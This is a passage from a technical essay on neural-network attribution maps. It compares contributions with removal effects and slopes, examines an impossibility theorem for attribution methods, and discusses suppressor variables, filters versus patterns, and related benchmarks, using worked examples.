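Groß and colleagues state that overlap with a known motif measures plausibility, or agreement with what should matter, rather than faithfulness to the model's computation. They consider faithfulness "established by construction" for B-cos networks because the prediction is exactly the sum of the contributions. *FaCT* also describes its explanations as faithful by design.

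The first half of this argument is right, and it limits what the high scores can prove. An overlap of 0.96 is good evidence that the map highlights the chemically relevant atoms. It is weaker evidence about the network, although a network that classifies every molecule correctly must somehow get its information from those atoms.

Exactness alone doesn't support the second half, since the squared-value split is exact too. Groß and colleagues could make the better argument that the B-cos map uses the factors the network actually computed, so an error in those factors would change the prediction as well as the map. This rules out the kind of mistake that a separate explanation program can make, such as fitting a simple model that behaves differently from the real one.

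But freezing the cosines is still a choice, and it means the map leaves out how the features determined the weights. Experiments are needed to show whether such a map helps predict the network's behaviour, and the researchers who built these models have run or proposed some. Wang and colleagues masked tokens, *FaCT* deleted concepts, and Groß and colleagues name tests of faithfulness on realistic graphs as a next step.

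For every photograph, the contributions of a B-cos ResNet-50 sum to the part of the logit that depends on the image. But in the benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, their ranking of the 16 patches has a correlation of only 0.314 with the effects of deleting those patches.

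## Contribution and the effect of changing a feature

A B-cos map only loosely matches the effects of deleting patches, because contributions and deletion effects are different quantities. A contribution is one term in the sum that the network computed for the original photograph. A deletion effect is the difference between the network's outputs with and without the patch, and the network computes new weights when the patch is removed.

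The causal importance of a feature is the change in the model's output when that feature takes a new value and all the other features keep theirs. It depends on the new value. The removal effect is the causal importance when the new value is the baseline, and the slope describes the effect of very small changes. These quantities describe only the model's behavior. For example, entering 37 °C for a patient with a fever changes the infection score but has no effect on the patient's illness.

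### What the map leaves out

Let x′ be the input x with feature i set to zero. A network without a bias remainder gives these two outputs:

f(x) = wᵢ(x)xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ(x)xⱼ

f(x′) = Σ_{j≠i} wⱼ(x′)xⱼ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

removal effect = wᵢ(x)xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wⱼ(x) − wⱼ(x′))xⱼ

The term wᵢ(x)xᵢ is the contribution. The sum after it adds up the changes in the other features' weights, each multiplied by that feature's value. The map does not show these changes because it uses only the weights at x. If the network has biases, any change in the bias remainder also adds to the removal effect.

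In the ReLU network worked out by hand earlier, x₁ contributed 6 to an output of 5 at (2, 1). Setting x₁ to zero switches one hidden unit off and another on, which changes the weight of x₂ from −1 to 6. The removal effect of x₁ is therefore 6 + (−1 − 6) × 1 = −1, so the output rises by 1. Setting x₂ to zero leaves the same units active, so no weight changes and the removal effect equals x₂'s contribution of −1.

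A feature's contribution is thus the effect of removing it while holding fixed the weights the network computed for x. One could measure this by storing the gates, cosines and attention weights from the original run and reusing them after removing the feature, whereas the real network would recompute them.

The slope has a similar formula. Differentiating Σⱼ wⱼ(x)xⱼ with the product rule gives

slope with respect to feature i = wᵢ(x) + Σⱼ xⱼ × ∂wⱼ/∂xᵢ

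This sum includes feature i, whose weight may depend on its own value. The sum is zero inside a linear region of a ReLU network, because no weight changes there, but it is usually nonzero in a B-cos network.

Both gaps appear in the function (w · x)²/‖x‖ with w = (0.6, 0.8), which was split in several ways earlier. Its output at (2, 1) is 1.79.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1.07 | 0.72 | 1.79 |
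| Change in the other feature's weight, times its value | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Removal effect | 1.15 | 1.07 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic weight | 0.54 | 0.72 | |
| Part of the slope from changing weights | −0.18 | 0.36 | |
| Slope | 0.36 | 1.07 | |

The removal effects sum to 0.43 more than the output. This excess is the interaction between the features, which the sum counts twice because removing either feature removes it. Although x₁ has the larger contribution, x₂ has the larger slope, and a small increase in x₂ raises the output three times as much as the same increase in x₁. The input points at 27° and the weights at 53°, so increasing x₂ turns the input towards the weights, while increasing x₁ turns it away.

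Even the sign of a contribution can mislead, because increasing a feature with a positive contribution can lower the output. A B-cos unit with weights (0.28, 0.96) has an output of 3.2 at (4, 3), with contributions of 0.90 and 2.30. Increasing x₁ from 4 to 5 lowers the output to 3.14, and setting it to zero lowers the output to 2.76. As x₁ increases from zero, the output peaks before x₁ reaches 4 and then starts to fall.

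Ancona and colleagues connect the slope with the removal effect, which equals the feature's value times its average slope as that feature alone grows from zero. In the table's example, the slope of x₁ falls from 0.96 at x₁ = 0 to 0.36 at x₁ = 2. Its average is 0.57, which multiplied by 2 gives 1.15. Gradient × Input uses only the final slope, and Integrated Gradients averages the slope as all the features grow together.

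### Saturation and redundancy

A feature's contribution differs most from the effect of removing it when the input contains more evidence than is needed to produce the output. The function 1 − relu(1 − x) from an earlier section is flat at x = 2, so the contribution of x is zero there, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. This drop comes entirely from the bias remainder, which is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues exclude this case with an axiom requiring a feature to have a nonzero contribution if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and the model's outputs for them differ.

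Leaving out the biases does not prevent saturation, because another feature can take the place of the constant. Replacing both 1s with x₂ gives

x₂ − relu(x₂ − x₁)

For positive features, this is the smaller of the two. At (3, 1) the output is 1 and the contributions are 0 and 1, the same as those of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. But setting x₁ to zero reduces the output to 0, even though its contribution is 0. The axiom does not apply here because both features differ from the baseline.

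Two features can also each contribute although removing either one changes nothing. Consider this bias-free network:

output = ½relu(x₁ + x₂) + ½relu(x₁ − 2x₂) + ½relu(x₂ − 2x₁)

At (1, 1), only the first unit is active. The output is 1, and each feature contributes 0.5. The output is still 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and it is 0 at (0, 0). When x₁ changes from 1 to 0 and x₂ stays at 1, the weight of x₂ doubles from 0.5 to 1, which keeps the output at 1.

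Components inside a language model can compensate for one another in the same way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel, by how strongly each one favours one answer over another. It uses the scores only to rank the heads. The scores need not add up to the effect of an intervention, because later steps are nonlinear and other components can preserve the preference after a head's output is set to zero.

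Removing features in groups reveals some of this redundancy. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which remains recognisable without any single pixel but not so easily without a wheel. Similarly, Ancona and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients gave large values to the empty space in the middle of a handwritten 0, although removing single pixels there had little effect. When they removed pixels cumulatively, the ranking by removal effect changed the output faster at first, but the ranking by Integrated Gradients did better after about 20 pixels. Filling one pixel of the empty centre probably matters little, but filling many makes the shape less like a 0.

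### An impossibility theorem

People often use maps to answer questions about changes, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, mentioned earlier, limits how well Integrated Gradients, SHAP and similar methods can answer them. It applies to methods with two properties. Writing Φⱼ for the amount the method gives to feature j, they are:

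- Completeness: Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then Φⱼ is the amount the method would give feature j for its own function alone.

The baseline can be a single input or a whole distribution of inputs.

Now choose a feature j, a range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, and two ways in which the output might behave there, g₀ and g₁. For example, g₀ might rise with the feature and g₁ fall. A user looks at the map and decides between them, perhaps with the help of a coin. The specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models that follow g₀, and the sensitivity is the lowest over all models that follow g₁. The theorem states that

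specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the map and flips a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the map can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem needs two further assumptions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the chosen range, which a baseline of zero usually does. The set of possible models must also contain functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the range and continue in straight pieces outside it, which sufficiently large ReLU networks with biases can represent.

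The proof uses models that depend on feature j alone. For such a model, the two properties imply that

Φⱼ = f(xⱼ) − average of f over the baseline

The model's behaviour near xⱼ determines the first term of the contribution, the output at xⱼ, but not the second, the output at the baseline. Suppose the feature's value is 2 and the baseline is 0. Between 1.5 and 2.5, one model's output is x − 1 and another's is 3 − x. Both outputs are 1 at x = 2, but the first is rising and the second is falling. Below 1.5, each can continue in a straight line to any value at x = 0. If both reach 1 there, both models give the feature a contribution of 1 − 1 = 0.

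The user sees the same map for both models, so they choose "falling" with the same probability p for each. They are therefore correct with probability p for the falling model and 1 − p for the rising one, and these probabilities sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues construct such pairs of models for any two behaviours and any desired contribution.

The theorem is about the worst case, but they also give an average result for a very simple family of models:

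f(x) = axⁿ − x

Here n is a fixed whole number of at least 2, and a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The input is x = 1. The baseline values average zero, and their nth powers average between ½ and 1. The contribution and the slope then have different signs for at least a quarter of the models. For instance, with n = 2 and an average square of 0.75, the contribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 4, as it is for about 31% of the models, the contribution is negative even though increasing x raises the output.

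Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of images. They took 20 test examples and, in each, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the map predicted the better direction and whether it identified features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

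SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some of the tabular datasets, plain slopes did much better, as did SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes at nearby inputs, and LIME, which fits a linear model to nearby outputs. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

The image results are weaker evidence against exact maps in particular, because slopes also failed on images. Single pixels also have tiny effects, and when Bilodeau and colleagues tried much smaller changes, the computed output sometimes did not change at all.

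*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but proves a different theorem, about rankings of strongly correlated features. These rankings can differ between models that fit the data about equally well.

### Whether the theorem covers contribution maps

Bilodeau and colleagues tested neither Gradient × Input nor B-cos maps, and their theorem does not automatically apply to either. Its richness assumption fails for bias-free ReLU networks, which satisfy f(kx) = k f(x) for positive k. If such a network depends on a single feature, its output for positive values of that feature is a straight line through zero. The proof requires a line that can take any value at x = 0, but this line always has the value 0 there. Away from the boundaries between linear regions, the dynamic weights of these networks equal the slopes, so they correctly predict the direction in which the output moves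 when a feature changes by a sufficiently small amount.

The original B-cos networks of 2022 follow the same scaling rule, so the assumption fails for them too. Attention and layer normalisation generally break the rule, so networks that use them would need a separate analysis.

The theorem's other assumptions also fit freezing poorly. The theorem assumes that a method gives each function one map. A frozen map depends on the particular calculation, so two networks with identical outputs can have different frozen maps. Linearity in the theorem's sense can therefore fail.

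Completeness relative to a baseline is a problem for networks with six colour channels, because no real image has zeros in all six. The contributions in these networks sum to the output itself, not to the difference from another image's output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring exactness without a baseline contradicts other axioms. For example, no feature affects a nonzero constant function, so every contribution should be zero, but the contributions have to sum to the constant.

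The six-channel code also lets a network without biases compute some functions that would otherwise need them. If r is a colour value and r̄ = 1 − r is its negative, the bias-free function (r + r̄) − relu(r̄ − r) equals 1 for every r above one half. As a function of the colour, it saturates, as a network with biases can.

A map that falls outside the theorem can still be an unreliable predictor of what happens when a feature changes. At (4, 3), the B-cos unit with weights (0.28, 0.96) has dynamic weights of (0.224, 0.768). A linear classifier with these fixed weights has the same output and the same map at that input, but a small increase in x₁ raises the linear classifier's output and lowers the B-cos unit's. The same construction works for any model with dynamic linearity, because a linear classifier can always be given the model's dynamic weights at one input. The map alone therefore does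 not determine how the weights will change.

### A record of the calculation

Defenders of contribution maps can reply that a contribution describes what the network computed and isn't meant to predict the effect of changing a feature. Similarly, an itemised restaurant bill is correct even if subtracting the price of the wine doesn't give the total without it, since cancelling the wine might also cancel a discount on the food.

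This defence is sound for questions about the total. The contributions of 1.07 and 0.72 add up to the output of 1.79, while the removal effects add up to more than that. In the redundant network, both removal effects are zero, which could suggest that neither feature mattered. Contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 better describe where the output of 1 came from.

But the defence does not cover how people often use such numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Ancona and colleagues recommend global attributions to identify the marginal effect of a feature's presence, although they prove that all the methods they compare match the removal effects of every group of features only if the model behaves linearly. A user needs the removal effect to learn what would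 happen without a feature, or the slope to improve a score slightly.

### When contributions predict effects

The removal effect equals the contribution when the remaining weights and any bias remainder stay the same, or when their changes cancel. This always holds for a linear classifier. In a ReLU network, it holds for any change that leaves the same units active, even if the network has biases. It roughly holds for networks that process parts of the input separately, such as BagNet-33.

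An estimate also has to match the intervention. Dhawan (2026) tested this in *FlyHack* on a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 classes of connections between cell types. The features here are connections inside the network, not its inputs. Dhawan changed each connection separately in ten trained versions of the model and measured the effect on two responses to motion. Each estimate was a slope multiplied by the size of the change, much like Gradient × Input.

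| Estimate calculated for | Actual intervention | Rank correlation, two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the connection to zero | Setting the connection to zero | 0.90 and 0.89 |
| Setting the connection to zero | Replacing its signal with an average | 0.19 and 0.06 |
| Replacing its signal with an average | Replacing its signal with an average | 0.88 and 0.86 |

The average came from films that showed motion in other directions. The mismatched estimates were still useful for finding the most important connections, ranking a connection from the true top 20 above one outside it about 93% of the time. A contribution measured from zero may therefore identify important features but poorly predict the effect of setting them to their average values.

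*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) also suggests that large contributions predict the effect of changing a feature better than small ones do. It traces a target feature in an image transformer's summary token back to features of the image patches. Changing the patch features with the highest attributions moved the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active features and 0.01 for those with the lowest attributions. The changes to the top features were larger, but even per unit of change their effect was about ten times that of the random ones.

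*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with the effects of ablating tokens in two language models. The correlation between the two was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens had small attributions and noise affected their order. Slopes can be a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), slope-based predictions of the effect of deleting one internal feature had the right sign far more often than predictions from probes.

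Slope-based estimates also fail completely for some quantities. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measures how much deleting a feature changes a language model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and positive when they differ. The divergence has its minimum at the unchanged model, so its slope there is zero, and every slope-based estimate is zero whatever the true effect. The study therefore deleted each feature and ran the model again.

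### Running the model again

The direct way to check a contribution is to change the feature to a value that fits the question, run the model again and compare the change in the output with the contribution. If the two differ, a backward pass on the changed input shows which of the other weights have changed. Detecting a flat or curved response requires several replacement values.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough to detect whether a feature matters within a range of width δ. They assume that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. The user tries n random values from the range and decides that the feature matters if any run shows an effect. This never raises a false alarm, and if the true effect reaches ε somewhere in the range, the probability of detecting it is at least

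1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This is because an output that has changed by ε cannot return to its old value immediately. A stretch of width 2ε/L around that point therefore shows some effect, and each random value has a 2ε/(Lδ) chance of landing in it. With L = 1, a range of δ = 0.05 and an effect of ε = 0.01, this chance is 40%, so five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the effect. Searching over ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

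Testing every colour value of a photograph separately would take about 150,000 runs. A practical compromise is to use the map to choose promising features or regions to test. The user should also test some regions with small contributions, because saturated features can have contributions of zero.

Testing features one at a time may not show which small group of them would work together. Dhawan ranked the fly model's 604 connections by the measured effect of removing each one separately, then kept the highest-ranked connections and set the rest to zero. A median of 320 connections was needed to reproduce the model's responses to motion.

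The changed input may also be unlike anything in the training data. In the benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, deleting the most damaging patch lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 34 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 23 points afterwards. About a third of the original loss therefore probably came from the unfamiliar hole rather than the missing part of the object. Replacing a patch with realistic content can reduce this problem, but the result then depends on the replacement.

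### Interventions on hidden units

Units inside a network also contribute to its output, and researchers can switch them off without removing part of the photograph. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure and test them by switching units off. Their method, CODEC, extends Integrated Gradients to hidden units. As the input moves from the baseline to the photograph, each hidden unit's activity changes. CODEC multiplies each small change by the slope of the output with respect to that unit and adds the results. With small enough steps, the contributions of a complete layer sum to the change in the output.

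Melander and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They added up the contributions in each channel, the set of units that apply the same filter at different positions. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tended to contribute together, which they call modes. The autoencoder used only positive contributions and no class labels.

For each class, they selected the mode most closely correlated with it and either removed the mode's most important channels or kept only those channels. In one example, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from two modes, greatly reduced accuracy for black widow spiders but hardly affected other classes. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across the 1,000 classes, choosing channels this way worked better than choosing them by their activity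 and required fewer channels to eliminate a class. Removing the channels of all the dog-related modes in later layers left the network unable to classify dogs.

These experiments are good evidence that contributions can be used to find the channels a network needs for a class. They are less informative about the size of a single contribution, because they measure accuracy after removing a group of channels and do not compare each channel's contribution with the effect of removing it alone. Activity is also a fairly weak baseline, since a channel can be very active without affecting the output.

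The results were weaker for a vision transformer. Removing an attention layer, or the fully connected layer that follows it, from one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the skip connection still carried information from earlier blocks. Contributions inside these layers therefore do not account for the whole output, but they still identified the relevant channels better than activity did. In the deeper half of the transformer, removing channels chosen by their activity after each block harmed other classes more than the intended one, which suggests that some channels responded strongly to a class while lowering the output for it.

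## Contribution and what a feature says about the label

Contributions, slopes and removal effects all describe the model, but people also use contribution maps to learn about the data. A doctor who sees that a blood value made a large contribution to a diagnosis may conclude that this value is a sign of the disease. That is correct only if the feature is informative, meaning that its value and the true label are statistically dependent. Even in an accurate model, a feature with a large contribution may not be informative.

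### A model that subtracts noise

Suppose the true label is a signal s, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two sensors record

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

where n is noise that has nothing to do with s. The second sensor records only noise, so guessing the label from x₂ is no better than flipping a coin. The first sensor records the signal, but the noise can hide it. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of x₁ matches the label 69% of the time. The linear model x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and always gives the correct label.

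| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

When the noise is 2, the suppressor variable x₂ contributes −2. When the noise is −2, the informative feature contributes against the correct label, and only the suppressor contributes towards it. The removal effect and Gradient × Input give the same numbers because the model is linear. Using the average input as the baseline also leaves the numbers unchanged, because both features average zero.

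Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an everyday example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model predicts better if it compares each patient with what is normal for their age. Suppose that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the model computes

score = pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

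A 70-year-old with a pressure of 145 gets a score of 10. Relative to a 50-year-old with a normal pressure of 125, the pressure contributes 20 and the age −10. The −10 only corrects for the higher pressure that is normal at 70, but a doctor might take it to mean that old age protects against the disease.

### Filters and patterns

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from data, from a pattern, the way the signal appears in the data. In the sensor example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in x₁. A filter's weights have to amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a single weight does not show which of these it is doing.

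Haufe and colleagues wrote about brain recordings, where each feature comes from one measurement channel, such as an electrode. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs the pattern, because relying on the filter could lead to cutting in the wrong place.

For linear models, they prove that each set of filters has exactly one corresponding set of patterns:

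A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

The columns of W are the filters and those of A are the patterns. Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features, and Σ_ŝ is that of the model's outputs. The result assumes that whatever the patterns leave unexplained in the data is uncorrelated with the outputs. For a model with a single output ŝ, the formula becomes

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

so each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one feature and the output, divided by the output's variance. In the sensor example, x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The output has a variance of 1. Therefore

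a = (5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The uninformative feature can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, although only x₁ differs between the classes. Using both features raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. The formula again gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

A pattern doesn't show which features the model uses. Suppose a third sensor also records the signal, with its own noise. The model x₁ − x₂ is already perfect and gives x₃ a weight of zero, but the third entry of the pattern is 1 because x₃ is correlated with the output.

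The filter and pattern can also be combined into an exact map. The products wᵢaᵢ always sum to 1, since w · Σₓw is the variance of the output, so multiplying each product by the output splits the output exactly. In the sensor example, x₁ gets the whole output and x₂ gets nothing, regardless of the noise. PatternAttribution builds on these products. An exact map can therefore avoid crediting a suppressor, but this requires the covariances of the data, which can't be obtained from the model's weights alone. Each feature's fraction of the output is also the same for every input, so these fractions are of little use for explaining an individual case.

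### Tests with known informative features

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested explanation methods on artificial images of 8×8 pixels. The class determined the brightness of two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A random distractor, unrelated to the class, produced blobs in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class, to cancel the distractor in the upper left. Every pixel also had correlated noise.

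They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. The classifiers were almost perfect at the highest strength. They then compared the absolute value of each pixel's importance with the known set of informative pixels. Their main score is the probability that a random informative pixel ranks above a random uninformative one. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

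Four methods came close to a perfect score: the linear pattern; its extensions to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution; and FIRM, which measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature. LIME scored about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a feature's values and measure the loss of accuracy. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored in between. LRP's result is the most relevant to contribution maps because its basic rule gives weight times value in a linear classifier. LRP and the shuffling methods gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, where the signal appeared without the distractor.

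PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored well, but their maps for single images closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for two features, x₁ and x₂, whose noise has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. Only x₁ contains the signal. The best linear classifier gives x₁ the weight α and x₂ the weight −αcs₁/s₂, where α scales the weight vector to length 1.

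| Method | Importance of the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Slope | −αcs₁/s₂ |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | −(αcs₁/s₂) × x₂ |
| Setting the feature's weight to zero and measuring the added error | α²c²s₁² |
| Shuffling the feature and measuring the added error | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Pattern | 0 |
| FIRM | 0 |

The second row is exactly the contribution of x₂. LIME and Integrated Gradients also involve the suppressor, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that reverses a decision. A version of SHAP that allows for correlations between features does too, and the amount it gives x₂ depends on the value of x₁. One version of Shapley values gives the suppressor zero, but Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that this holds only for this example and a particular approximation.

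The third and fourth rows matter for the deletion tests described earlier. Removing a suppressor makes the model worse, so a map that highlights it does well on a deletion test. In the sensor example, setting x₂ to zero in every input reduces accuracy from 100% to 69%. A map can therefore pass every faithfulness test and still highlight features unrelated to the label.

Neither paper reports how common the problem is. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

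One study suggests that how well a feature predicts the label may have little influence on contribution maps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermark. The networks from the first setting used the watermark, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the watermark no longer depended on the class.

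Clark and colleagues then applied five methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, to test images with and without the watermark. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance of the watermark's area, while the training setting explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The watermark also received much less importance when bright pixels were encoded as small numbers, as expected of methods that multiply by the feature's value.

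These results are strong evidence against using such maps to find out whether a watermark predicts the label, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the networks. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so the watermark probably affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the maps, which could have shown whether the watermark counted towards "dog".

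### Fewer false positives in non-linear models

The pattern formula assumes a linear model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output across training examples, giving more weight to those near the input. The result is a local pattern, which, unlike a contribution map, does not sum to the network's output.

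They illustrate the method with three features:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor. A model can recover the label from the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the slopes of this product with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 2 and 1, which gives the suppressor as much weight as x₁. Multiplying the slopes by the covariance matrix of the features gives (1, 2, 0).

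This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it applies to PatternLocal only if distant examples count almost as much as near ones. Very close examples scatter about equally in every direction, so if only they count, the covariance matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity and the pattern returns to the original slopes, including the suppressor's. The size of the neighbourhood therefore determines how much of the false credit disappears.

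Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark of artificial images that contain Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background. In some versions the noise is correlated between pixels, so a network can use the background to help remove noise from the shapes. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. With moving shapes and correlated noise, however, simple edge detectors did as well or better. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise, every method except PatternLocal got worse.

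The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are mixed. In the table, "distance" measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. "Outside" is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions. Lower values are better for both.

| Map | Distance, all values | Outside, all values | Distance, values above 0.9 | Outside, values above 0.9 |
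|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

PatternLocal is better than LIME throughout, but Integrated Gradients is better than both when all values count. When only the highest values count, PatternLocal has the smallest distance, though Integrated Gradients still places less importance outside the lesions. These results do not support the claim by Gjølbye and colleagues that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods. They also chose PatternLocal's settings by comparing maps with the known truth on separate images, which is impossible with real data.

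*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines another approach, removing the correlations between features. In the sensor example, one could replace x₁ with x₁ − x₂ and keep x₂ unchanged. The best model then gives x₂ a weight of zero. The prediction still depends on the second sensor, because the new first feature contains its reading, but the map no longer shows this.

### Two meanings of importance

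Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label. They argue that people already assume this when they see a highlighted feature. A scientist might spend years studying a brain region that only helped a model cancel noise. A doctor who knows a highlighted feature is unrelated to the disease might reject an accurate model.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a model must include everything the output depends on. If the second sensor fails and reads zero, the model x₁ − x₂ starts making mistakes, and an engineer who had seen x₂ marked as unimportant would not know to check that sensor. Wilming and colleagues cite Janzing and colleagues, who in 2020 defended the version of SHAP that treats features as independent. That version gives the suppressor its full contribution of −2. The alternative, which uses the correlations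 in the data, can give nonzero contributions to features the model ignores.

The two sides would accept different tests. The first would use a dataset in which some features are known to be independent of the label, and count any importance given to those features as an error. The second would change one feature, leave the others alone and run the model again. If the output changed, they would count giving that feature no importance as an error. No map can pass both tests on the sensor example. The inputs (3, 2) and (3, 0) differ only in x₂ and give the outputs 1 and 3, so with (3, 0) as the baseline, the axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues described earlier requires a nonzero contribution for x₂, which is an error under the first test.

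Wilming and colleagues object that changing x₂ alone creates inputs that could not occur. In the sensor data, more noise always raises both readings and leaves the output unchanged. The model therefore uses x₂ even though its output is statistically independent of x₂. This distinction matters to a regulator who finds that a hiring model uses applicants' sex. Haufe and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that the model may use sex to discriminate, or to remove a difference between the sexes that is unrelated to the quality of their work. The regulator cannot tell which from the contribution of sex alone.

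The first side's definition has its own difficulty with features that are informative only in combination. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1 at random and the label is their product. Each feature alone is independent of the label, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe agree that testing one feature at a time is not enough for such cases. *XAI-TRIS* includes a task of this kind and counts both shapes as important, although no single pixel depends on the label. But a suppressor also becomes informative once another feature is known. Statistical dependence on the label therefore cannot distinguish suppressors from features like these without some knowledge of how the data arose.

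Much of the disagreement disappears if users say whether they want to know what the model computed or what predicts the label. A contribution of −2 describes the model's computation correctly but is a poor guide to what predicts the label. To learn what predicts the label, users can test each feature's association with it in the data and report the result beside the map. A large contribution without any association would suggest a suppressor or an interaction.

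### Suppressors in a B-cos unit

A suppressor still gets a nonzero contribution when a model's weights are aligned with its input. A B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights along (1, −1) has an output of 0.14 at (3, 2), with contributions of 0.42 and −0.28. These have the same ratio as the linear model's 3 and −2. Without noise, the input is (1, 0) and the output is 0.5. The output always has the sign of the signal, but its size depends on the noise because the unit divides by the length of the input.

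Alignment might still discourage a network from using suppressors. Noise moves the input along the direction (1, 1), so the weights must be at right angles to that direction to cancel it. More noise brings the input closer to (1, 1) in direction, so it aligns worse with the weights. At (3, 2), the cosine is only 0.20. Weights along (1, 0) would align much better and give an output of 2.50, but the unit would then ignore x₂ and get 31% of the labels wrong. Training that rewards large outputs as well as correct ones could therefore favour a less accurate solution with fewer suppressors.

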